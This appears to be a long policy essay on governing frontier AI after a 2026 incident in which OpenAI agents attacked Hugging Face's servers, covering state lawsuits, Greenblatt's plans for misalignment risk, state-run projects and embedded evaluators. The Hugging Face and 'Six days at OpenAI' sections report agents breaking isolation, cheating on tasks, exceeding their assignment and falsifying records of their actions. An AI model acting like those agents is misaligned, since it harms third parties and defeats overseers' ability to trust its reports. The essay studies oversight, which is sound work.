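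In July, hundreds of AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers without triggering SB 53's main reporting duty, which exposed a larger gap in the law. Jonathan Snow, a state emergency official, told a hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report, Mission Local reported. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident if someone dies or is injured. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of catastrophe.

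California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September, subpoenaed OpenAI around the end of that month, and sued on 16 November. News reports describe claims of public nuisance and unfair competition, both based on general laws much older than SB 53. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because the company tested dangerous models in a flawed environment. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

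California has struggled to get information from OpenAI. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), Bonta's office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but has not answered detailed questions about the incidents. The complaint describes the company's response to subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages. No court has tested these claims. A lawsuit can at least lead a judge to order the company to release records it won't hand over voluntarily.

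Bonta wants the judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the allegedly risky ones, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked for a more drastic order that would stop OpenAI's work on frontier models unless a third party oversees it, as Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* reported.

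If either state succeeds, a court could set conditions for the research itself, which the new AI laws don't allow officials to do. But a judge would have to hear opposing experts and decide whether a test environment is safe enough, and a judge is even less likely than a company executive to know which expert is right. Courts are better at establishing what went wrong in July than at deciding which experiments should happen next.

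### A voluntary accord and a call for binding rules

The US federal government has so far relied on companies' promises. On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord on "super intelligence". CBS News reported that the companies voluntarily committed to "robust internal controls" under the accord. They later accepted deadlines, which are not legally binding either.

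OpenAI had asked for more than this. On 9 September, Reuters reported that the company was calling for mandatory national safety rules. In August, it had also asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it once opposed, by requiring monitoring during model training and evaluation (Goryachev, 2026, *OpenAI Asks California to Strengthen SB 53*). This change would address one cause of the Hugging Face attack.

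A company may sincerely want binding rules and also benefit from them. If monitoring takes 20 percent more computing power, a company that does it is at a disadvantage until its rivals have to do the same. National rules might also replace stricter state laws, and large companies can afford compliance staff more easily than small ones. These motives are a reason to look at the details of a proposal, though they don't make it worse. Requiring companies to monitor training would change what OpenAI has to do much more than requiring them to publish another framework.

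Federal politics makes either kind of rule uncertain. Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development and in 2025 signed an executive order aimed at blocking state safety laws. Bonta and attorneys general from both parties have asked Congress to regulate. For now, an American company has binding duties in some states and is subject to a national accord that it can leave without penalty.

### Greenblatt's plans

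In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) considers how much safety work different leaders could make time for. He describes five situations with decreasing political will, ending with Plan E. Lead time is the time whoever is ahead can spend on safety before rivals catch up or, under an international agreement, the time the agreement provides.

| Plan | Who leads | Time for safety work |
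|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About ten years |
| B | The US government | One to three years |
| C | A leading AI company that is willing to spend its lead | Two to nine months |
| D | A small team inside a company that gives it little support | Almost none |
| E | Nobody makes a serious effort | None |

With ten years, governments could invest heavily in safety and raise capabilities slowly. Under Plan C, a company would use its few months to make AI systems trustworthy enough to take over the research, even if the handover was "janky". Under Plan D, the team would have limited computing power and would try to get as much useful safety research as possible from the AI systems, to prepare for a handover that could plausibly be safe. Greenblatt estimates a 7 percent risk of AI takeover under Plan A and a 75 percent risk under Plan E.

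These figures are one researcher's judgement, and no experiment could confirm them. If they are right, government leadership would make the world much safer. But Greenblatt considers how likely each plan is as well as how safe it would be, and he concludes that people should mainly work on Plans C and D, which makes the staff and leaders of AI companies especially important.

An invented example shows how this can favour the worse plans. Suppose Plan D has a 40 percent chance of happening and would carry a 40 percent risk of takeover. Research that cut this risk to 38 percent would lower the overall risk by 0.8 percentage points. A political campaign that shifted one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A would lower it by only 0.33 points. The campaign would do more good than the research if it could shift at least 2.5 points.

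The essay *Plan 1 and Plan 2* disputes the priority this reasoning implies. It argues that much more money already goes to making AI safe during a race than to stopping the race through international agreement. Even someone who thinks an agreement is unlikely might do more good by working on one, because so few people do. This argument is good if the first few campaigners achieve a lot, but if governments won't act until after a disaster, extra campaigners may achieve little however neglected the work is.

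*The current bottleneck is political will* gives a reason to doubt that governments will move quickly. It cites the example of DNA screening, in which companies that make DNA check orders for dangerous sequences. Experts have long recommended screening, it costs relatively little, and even the American AI Action Plan mentions it, but the US government still hasn't made it mandatory. Ten years of internationally supervised AI research would be much harder to agree on.

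The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI endorsed a coordinated slowdown in September 2026, which suggests more support for Greenblatt's Plans A and B than in October 2025. But Trump opposed the slowdown, and the accord he signed that month provides no lead time.

The pauses of 2026 show that company leaders will give up some time for safety, as Plan C requires. But OpenAI's two training pauses, of two weeks and 11 days, totaled less than a month, and both followed security failures. Plan C would take at least twice as long and begin before anything had gone wrong. Anthropic has also said it might not pause without a significant lead, so competition between evenly matched companies could rule out the plan.

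OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers is bad for Plan D, whichever side is right about the reasons. The plan relies on a few employees who can do good work with little support and perhaps persuade colleagues to take precautions. If such employees are afraid to speak to outside researchers, they lose some of their best help. Greenblatt was an outside contact of one of the three.

### What a state-run project would do

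Under a simple proposal for state control, the government would ban private companies from training the largest models and hire their researchers into one public agency. The agency would perform all five tasks of oversight. It could put half its computing power into alignment without losing customers, and researchers who now work for rival companies could share what they know.

Other versions leave companies a larger role. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) describes proposals under which only certified national centres could train or run frontier models, with continuous monitoring. Under other proposals, companies, universities and public laboratories would run powerful models together on shared secure computers. There are also plans for an international laboratory like CERN, the European physics centre, and for inspectors like those of the International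 Atomic Energy Agency.

A national project might not end the race. Parikh's *Five plans for navigating the intelligence explosion* describes a "dominance" plan in which an American agency or company gains a large lead over international competitors and uses it to work on safety. This provides time for safety work only if the lead is real and the project's leaders are willing to use it that way. Other countries might respond with their own projects, and a government that had justified its project by the need to stay ahead would find it hard to slow down.

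A public agency would also inherit much of the companies' expertise and many of their blind spots. Its director would be responsible for both building the next model and judging its safety, as Milton Shaw was responsible for both developing reactors and judging their safety at the Atomic Energy Commission. A government could avoid that mistake by having a separate body judge the results, but that body would need its own experts and full access to a project that might be secret.

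### Publishing alignment research while keeping capabilities private

*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* proposes that states keep control of the methods that make AI more capable but publish their alignment research, including code, training procedures and tests. Other laboratories would have to reproduce the results before anyone used a new model, and developers would have to disclose alignment failures. An independent authority with technical expertise would decide which research counts as alignment.

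The main argument for publishing alignment methods is that they don't help a rival build a more powerful model, but do make the rival's model less likely to escape control. If the United States found a better way to detect deception, for example, it would be safer if China used that method too. According to the essay, state agencies would probably resist publication, and legislators would have to require it.

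This argument is persuasive for some research, such as tools that reveal what happens inside a model. It is less convincing for training methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which can improve both alignment and capabilities. The essay acknowledges this and suggests leaving out the details that matter most for capabilities, but other researchers might then be unable to reproduce the work. Publishing every test would also let developers train their models to pass them.

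The proposal would still be better than the current system for many general questions, because outsiders could find errors that a company or agency had missed. It would help less with a finding about one company's model, such as the change in Astra's reasoning, because outsiders would still lack the model and its training records.

### Objections to putting the state in charge

Some critics doubt that a government could stop its own project at the right moment. They argue that distant committees would make the important decisions, and that officials who had staked their careers on the project might not recognise the danger. American scientists began work on the atomic bomb because of Germany's rival programme, but carried on after Germany surrendered in May 1945. Joseph Rotblat was a rare exception, having left the project months earlier when he learned that Germany had abandoned its own.

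Governments do sometimes abandon their own projects. President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme in 1969. Companies also find it hard to abandon a project they have promised to investors. The objection is stronger against a state that builds AI itself than against one that regulates companies, because officials can stop a company's project without admitting that one of their own has failed.

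Secrecy could also hide mistakes. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* points out that the public learned about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency only through leaks. In a classified AI project, a researcher who disagreed with the official safety assessment might face prison for showing it to an outside expert. Frontier companies keep secrets too, and OpenAI has dismissed researchers, but employees can leave for a rival and publish some of their work. A state project would need inspectors with security clearance from outside the agency, and its staff would need the right to take warnings directly to legislators.

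Whoever controls the most capable AI might gain too much power. Dictators have depended on workers to produce wealth, soldiers to obey and informers to watch people. AI could reduce their need for all three, so a government that owned the AI systems and commanded the police would face fewer limits than any past government.

Leaving AI with companies doesn't remove this danger. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who once worked at OpenAI, warns that one to three companies could take over all jobs while choosing the values of AI systems in secret, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Voters can't remove a company's chief executive, though a government can restrain the company. Voters can remove the government, but there may be no higher authority to restrain it. This favours having separate institutions build and oversee AI, whichever of them is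 public.

Finally, a law can require methods that turn out to be wrong. If a legislature had required companies in 2025 to monitor models' written reasoning, the requirement might have created false confidence once that reasoning became less informative. Even though SB 53 prescribes few methods, it was too narrow for the Hugging Face attack after seven months. Lawmakers can reduce the problem by setting a goal and letting a technical body revise the tests. SB 813 does this by requiring regular reviews of its criteria. But vague goals leave companies more room to decide what compliance means, so officials still need enough expertise to reject a weak test.

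### Whom Americans trust

Public opinion matters because voters who distrust an overseer may not support it when it imposes an expensive delay. Sargent and colleagues surveyed 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025 and weighted the answers to match the population. They asked how important it was for a responsible entity to monitor and oversee AI systems that rival or exceed human abilities. On a ten-point scale, 48 percent chose 10 and 78 percent chose 6 or higher.

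People were much less sure whom to trust with such systems. The most common answer was "none of the above". Of those who chose a type of institution, more than half preferred a multinational partnership or a public-private one. Private companies and the US government each had moderate support. The question was who should "manage and operate" the systems, so the answers show more about support for state-run projects than for regulators that check private ones.

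People who cared more about monitoring were less likely to choose private firms. With each extra point on the scale, the odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" rose by about 23 percent and the odds of choosing the US government by about 12 percent, while the odds of choosing private firms fell by about 9 percent. These figures adjust for age, income, sex and views on competition with China. People who were more worried about Chinese leadership in AI were more likely to choose the US government or private firms.

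Other surveys show little trust in companies. In an Anthropic survey of nearly 52,000 Americans, 15 percent trusted AI companies to make key decisions, according to Futurum Group's *Americans Want AI to Cure Cancer*. Campus Technology's *Who Do We Trust to Develop and Manage AI?* (2019) reported an older survey of 2,000 Americans, in which 50 percent trusted university researchers to build AI and 49 percent trusted the military. Trust in the military suggests that many people don't object to a state project in itself, though that survey was taken long before AI agents had attacked anyone.

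Support for government control also depends on what people would have to give up. Fathom's *AI Governance* reports that 83 percent of Americans supported slowing the development of artificial general intelligence until the risks were better understood. Respondents split almost evenly when asked about international coordination to manage the slowdown, and support fell further when they learned that the United States would lose some control over its own decisions. A government that wanted Greenblatt's ten years would have to persuade the public to accept that loss of control.

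## Independent evaluators working inside AI companies

As a middle course between leaving AI safety research to companies and handing it to the state, a company can keep running the research while outsiders see enough of it to judge and report on the results. People who do this from inside a company, with access to some of its staff, models and records, are called embedded evaluators. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give embedded evaluators about the same access as an employee. By December, critics were arguing that OpenAI's programme fell well short of that promise.

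### Why testing the finished model misses so much

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a model's final version shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons this isn't enough. A model can do serious harm while a company uses it internally, long before release. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where the model runs. And a model that recognizes a test may behave better during it than elsewhere.

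The attack on Hugging Face in July illustrates the first two. OpenAI's agents carried it out during an internal evaluation that the company's monitors did not cover, which nobody could have discovered by questioning a finished model.

Apollo has a stake in this argument, since its business is studying scheming and it is now one of OpenAI's embedded evaluators, but that doesn't affect whether the argument is sound. In 2025, METR had already gone somewhat further than testing when it reviewed a risk report by Anthropic. For that review, it had access to unredacted internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees.

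### The terms that decide whether it works

Access alone does not make an evaluator independent. Much depends on five terms of the arrangement:

- Who pays. An evaluator that lives on a company's fees may hesitate to offend it. METR takes no payment from developers for its assessments. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, roughly seven times what the American government's testing centre receives in a year.
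- Who chooses the questions. Suppose a company has finished 20 large training runs, of which 3 went badly wrong. Evaluators who pick five runs at random have about a 60 percent chance of including at least one of the three. If the company picks, and knows which runs went wrong, the chance can be zero.
- Which staff and records are open. Records show what the company measured, but an employee may know what it failed to measure.
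- Who may edit the report. A company needs to protect real secrets, but it can use the same power to remove embarrassing evidence.
- Who can end the contract. A company doesn't even have to break off a short assessment it dislikes. It can wait for the contract to run out and invite somebody else.

The terms for independent evaluators can change quickly, even between the same organisations. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's (2026) evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol before METR published it in June 2026. For the Hugging Face investigation that summer, OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the investigators could tell readers whether anything important was missing. METR and Redwood Research accepted stricter terms for their pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring, which overlapped with that investigation. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's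 AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI accompanied the two reviewers on site and issued them devices that stayed in the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. The reviewers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

Companies have a reasonable motive for some of this. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes their fear that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals. They have discussed having employees watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Evaluators can also be hacked. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

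A company's trade secrets can also be evidence about safety. For example, the disputed design of GPT-6 Astra is valuable to OpenAI's competitors and may help explain why the model's reasoning is harder to monitor. An evaluator who had to leave out the design could report the monitoring problem but not discuss one of its suspected causes.

### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack is the best-documented case of outsiders working inside a frontier company. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research carried it out. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes what they found and the conditions they worked under.

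The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to investigate. Six resembled ones that METR had proposed for such investigations a day earlier. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their misbehaviour. OpenAI first planned for the investigators to spend two days on its premises but invited them back twice, for six days in all. They spoke in some depth with nine researchers. They took no fee, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, and they estimate that they used about $400,000 worth.

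The evaluators found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had accidentally been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat. The attack seems to have grown out of their attempts to understand how the test would be scored, rather than from a plan to steal the answers. Some agents took part even though they recognised the attack was outside their assigned task. Agents also looked for ways to falsify records of their actions, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contained small falsifications.

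The later visits improved the evidence. At first the team had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. On the third visit it received almost 1,200, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. To check for gaps, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board. They also discovered that a word they had taken for a stage in a project was an agent's name. A report written after the planned two days would have contained that mistake and used about a quarter as many transcripts.

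Several of the questions that matter most for oversight were outside the agreed scope:

- whether the attack was part of a wider pattern
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- how training had produced the behaviour
- how well OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs worked

The investigators could not run the main model involved in the attack because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. They also had to ask OpenAI for data instead of searching its systems themselves. They could explain much of what the agents did, but because of these limits they could not tell the public whether OpenAI had fixed the cause.

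They also had too much to read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 English words, or about 50 hours of reading. At that length, 1,300 transcripts would take one person more than 30 working years to read. The team therefore relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, including some errors that the investigators did not notice for some time. Copies of Sol had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it lied to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed. Judging automated research was at least as hard for these outsiders as it is for a company's executives.

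The investigators also admit in a footnote that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing choices, though they stand by their conclusions. Evaluators who take no fee still face this pressure, because they need the company's goodwill to continue their work. The public also depends on that goodwill if it has no other way to learn what happens inside the company.

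### Anthropic and its business partner

Anthropic made the first promise in September, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that embedded evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". Unnamed sources told Reuters that on 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were still asking for strict control over publication, although Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed three days later. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, their conclusions and what they published. It reserved the right to comment on and approve new firms' reports until the two sides had established a working relationship.

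Anthropic's choice of the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator attracted the most criticism. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for this work directly, and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Anthropic and Accenture already had a joint business group. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and Accenture Team to Help Businesses Deploy AI* reported in December 2025 that the group would train around 30,000 people, and Anthropic announced a joint product meant to expand the use of its coding tool, Claude Code, in large companies.

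A group of evaluators published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Accenture fails that test because it helps to sell Claude, so a critical report about the model could hurt those sales and annoy Anthropic, its partner. Accenture signed a similar partnership with OpenAI days earlier, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). It may therefore have little reason to favour Anthropic over its main rival, but it still has a strong reason to want businesses to trust AI in general.

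Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled the standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding. It has also turned to evaluators with fewer ties to the company. Anthropic says it is giving a team from METR employee-like access and is in early discussions with several other organisations. METR is also investigating the break-ins by Claude models. This arrangement comes much closer to what the open letter asks for, though it will be easier to judge once METR publishes something Anthropic would have preferred to leave out.

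### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November and linked them to its commitments under the White House accord. In its announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said assessors would receive some of the resources its own researchers use. Depending on the assessment, these include source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models. The table gives each organisation's task and the main limits on it, mostly from documents quoted and discussed in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

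| Organisation | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or controls | Six people for four months, with staff contacts selected by OpenAI |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run, and a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with no publication of results about internal-only models |
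| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

Some of these terms are good. METR sets its own priorities within its one run, and the largest run is a sensible place to start because serious new behaviour may well appear there first. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the first assessment with another of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would cover how test results influence decisions to release a model. Outsiders have rarely seen that part of the process.

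Apollo published the most about the conditions it works under. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four things to examine: whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens during internal use, and whether the model's reasoning would reveal it. The last is close to what the invented safety team wanted to know about its model. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, citing TechCrunch, adds that Apollo will see the results of training runs, along with the models' reasoning and rewards, and can query versions saved partway through training. OpenAI may withhold material for technical or security reasons or to protect intellectual property, but not because it is unfavourable.

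Apollo can also tell the public how these limits affected its work. If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo may publish it only if it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may report the refusal, which gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse too often. But because the list of approved contacts is short, OpenAI might guess who had talked, and its staff know that the company dismissed three researchers in a dispute partly about contact with outsiders.

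Critics object most to the gap between these terms and Sam Altman's promise of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*). If an employee not on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the outside teams. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but other critics without a lawsuit make much the same complaints.

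Evaluators' access to internal messages could matter a great deal. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI staff noticed warning signs but let the evaluation continue. Evaluators who could read only training records might have found the agents' behaviour but not the staff's decision to continue. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. He still thinks OpenAI chose credible partners and that the work is worthwhile.

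Commercial ties are a smaller problem here than at Anthropic, but they exist. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work. According to Apollo Research's *About Apollo*, Apollo became a public benefit corporation in 2026 and offers a tool for monitoring AI agents. Apollo might gain sales of that tool from a frightening report, or lose a customer by angering an AI company. It bars staff from evaluating organisations in which they have a financial interest, but that rule does not cover Apollo's own interests.

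OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects the relationships to deepen, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. These points are fair, and four months with six people is far more than two days with three. The lack of a standard meant OpenAI had to invent its own terms, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI chose terms narrower than its chief executive had promised. By 4 December, researchers at Nightingale were warning that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

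### Boeing's employees as inspectors

American aviation illustrates the risk of having inspectors depend on the firm they inspect. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough staff to check every part of a new airliner, so it has long let manufacturers' employees do some of the checking. These employees used to report to the FAA on certification work, but from 2009 Boeing ran its own certification organisation, whose members answered to Boeing managers. An FAA office of around 45 people oversaw the roughly 1,500 Boeing employees who did this work.

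Boeing added software to its new 737 MAX that could push the aircraft's nose down when a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high. False readings set off the software on flights in October 2018 and March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

Investigators for the House of Representatives' transportation committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had learned years earlier how dangerous the software could be. One of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake in a simulator, and had judged the result catastrophic. Several Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this, but the investigators found no evidence that anyone told the agency. They also obtained a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 percent of the representatives who responded said they perceived potential undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the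 consequences of reporting it.

The software had become more powerful during development, and an international panel of regulators found that the FAA had not understood it well enough to assess it independently. So the agency had lost some of the knowledge it needed to supervise its representatives. Any government that relies on embedded evaluators and stops employing its own experts runs the same risk.

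American flying had become much safer over the decades in which the FAA delegated work, so the case doesn't show that delegation always fails. Boeing's engineers also knew its aircraft better than any official could. The committee found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own experts at Boeing's urging, so keeping the work inside the government would not have removed Boeing's influence.

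The comparison with AI also fails because embedded evaluators are more independent than Boeing's representatives were, but much less powerful. METR's and Apollo's staff work for organizations whose reputations depend on finding problems, and OpenAI can end their access but can't demote them. Accenture is closer to the Boeing case because of its shared business with Anthropic, though its staff also have a separate employer. The FAA could refuse to let an aircraft fly, and Boeing's representatives could withhold an approval that Boeing needed, whereas no American company needs an embedded evaluator's approval to release a model.

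Aircraft inspectors also had detailed standards, such as how rare a catastrophic failure has to be. AI evaluators have few such standards, and even a fully independent evaluator with full access could be wrong. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to draw conclusions from test results beyond the particular settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that results become less reliable as evaluators move from single models to groups of agents.

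### What a government could add

A government could fix some weaknesses of embedded evaluation without taking over the research. The most useful addition would be a legal right of access, since even a state institute can't complete its work without one. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), UK AISI could not properly test whether OpenAI's final safeguards worked before GPT-5.5 was released, so the public had only the company's word. The European Commission can demand access to models sold in the EU, but this power mostly doesn't cover research done before a model goes on sale there.

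American aviation offers a good model for investigating incidents. After a crash, the National Transportation Safety Board can demand records and question witnesses, and it neither promotes the industry nor regulates it. A similar body for AI could have entered OpenAI without an invitation and stayed until it understood how training had produced the agents' behaviour. It would not have had to worry about losing future access if its report was harsh.

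Public funding would also help with the problem of who pays evaluators. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, raised this question in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) and asked what business model could support their work. A government could collect a levy from the companies and let a public body assign evaluators. A levy of 0.1 percent on annual revenue of $50 billion would raise $50 million a year. The company would still pay, but it could no longer choose a friendly firm. The evaluators would then depend on the public body, which could come under the same political pressure as the American testing centre.

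Accreditation could enforce the open letter's rule against evaluators doing other commercial business. California's new law on approved assessors and its planned registry of auditors are early steps towards this. But officials would find it hard to accredit methods that researchers distrust. For now, it would make more sense to set conditions on ownership, funding and security, and let evaluators choose the tests. Few organisations can do this work, and even these conditions could exclude many of them, because some of the best already sell something to AI companies.

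Protection from dismissal would have to cover both the evaluators and the employees who talk to them. After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress gave the FAA a say in who represents it at manufacturers, protected those representatives' direct contact with the agency, and created penalties for pressuring them. A comparable AI law could require a company to justify to a public body any decision to end an evaluator's access early. It could also protect employees who answer an evaluator's questions, which California's whistleblower rules do not clearly do. Protecting these employees would impose little burden, and without their help even an evaluator with complete access to a company's files might never find out which ones are relevant.

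None of these measures would let an evaluator stop a release. In the invented example, the company's leaders would still decide whether to train the comparison model, but they could no longer keep outsiders from learning that there was a reason to train it.
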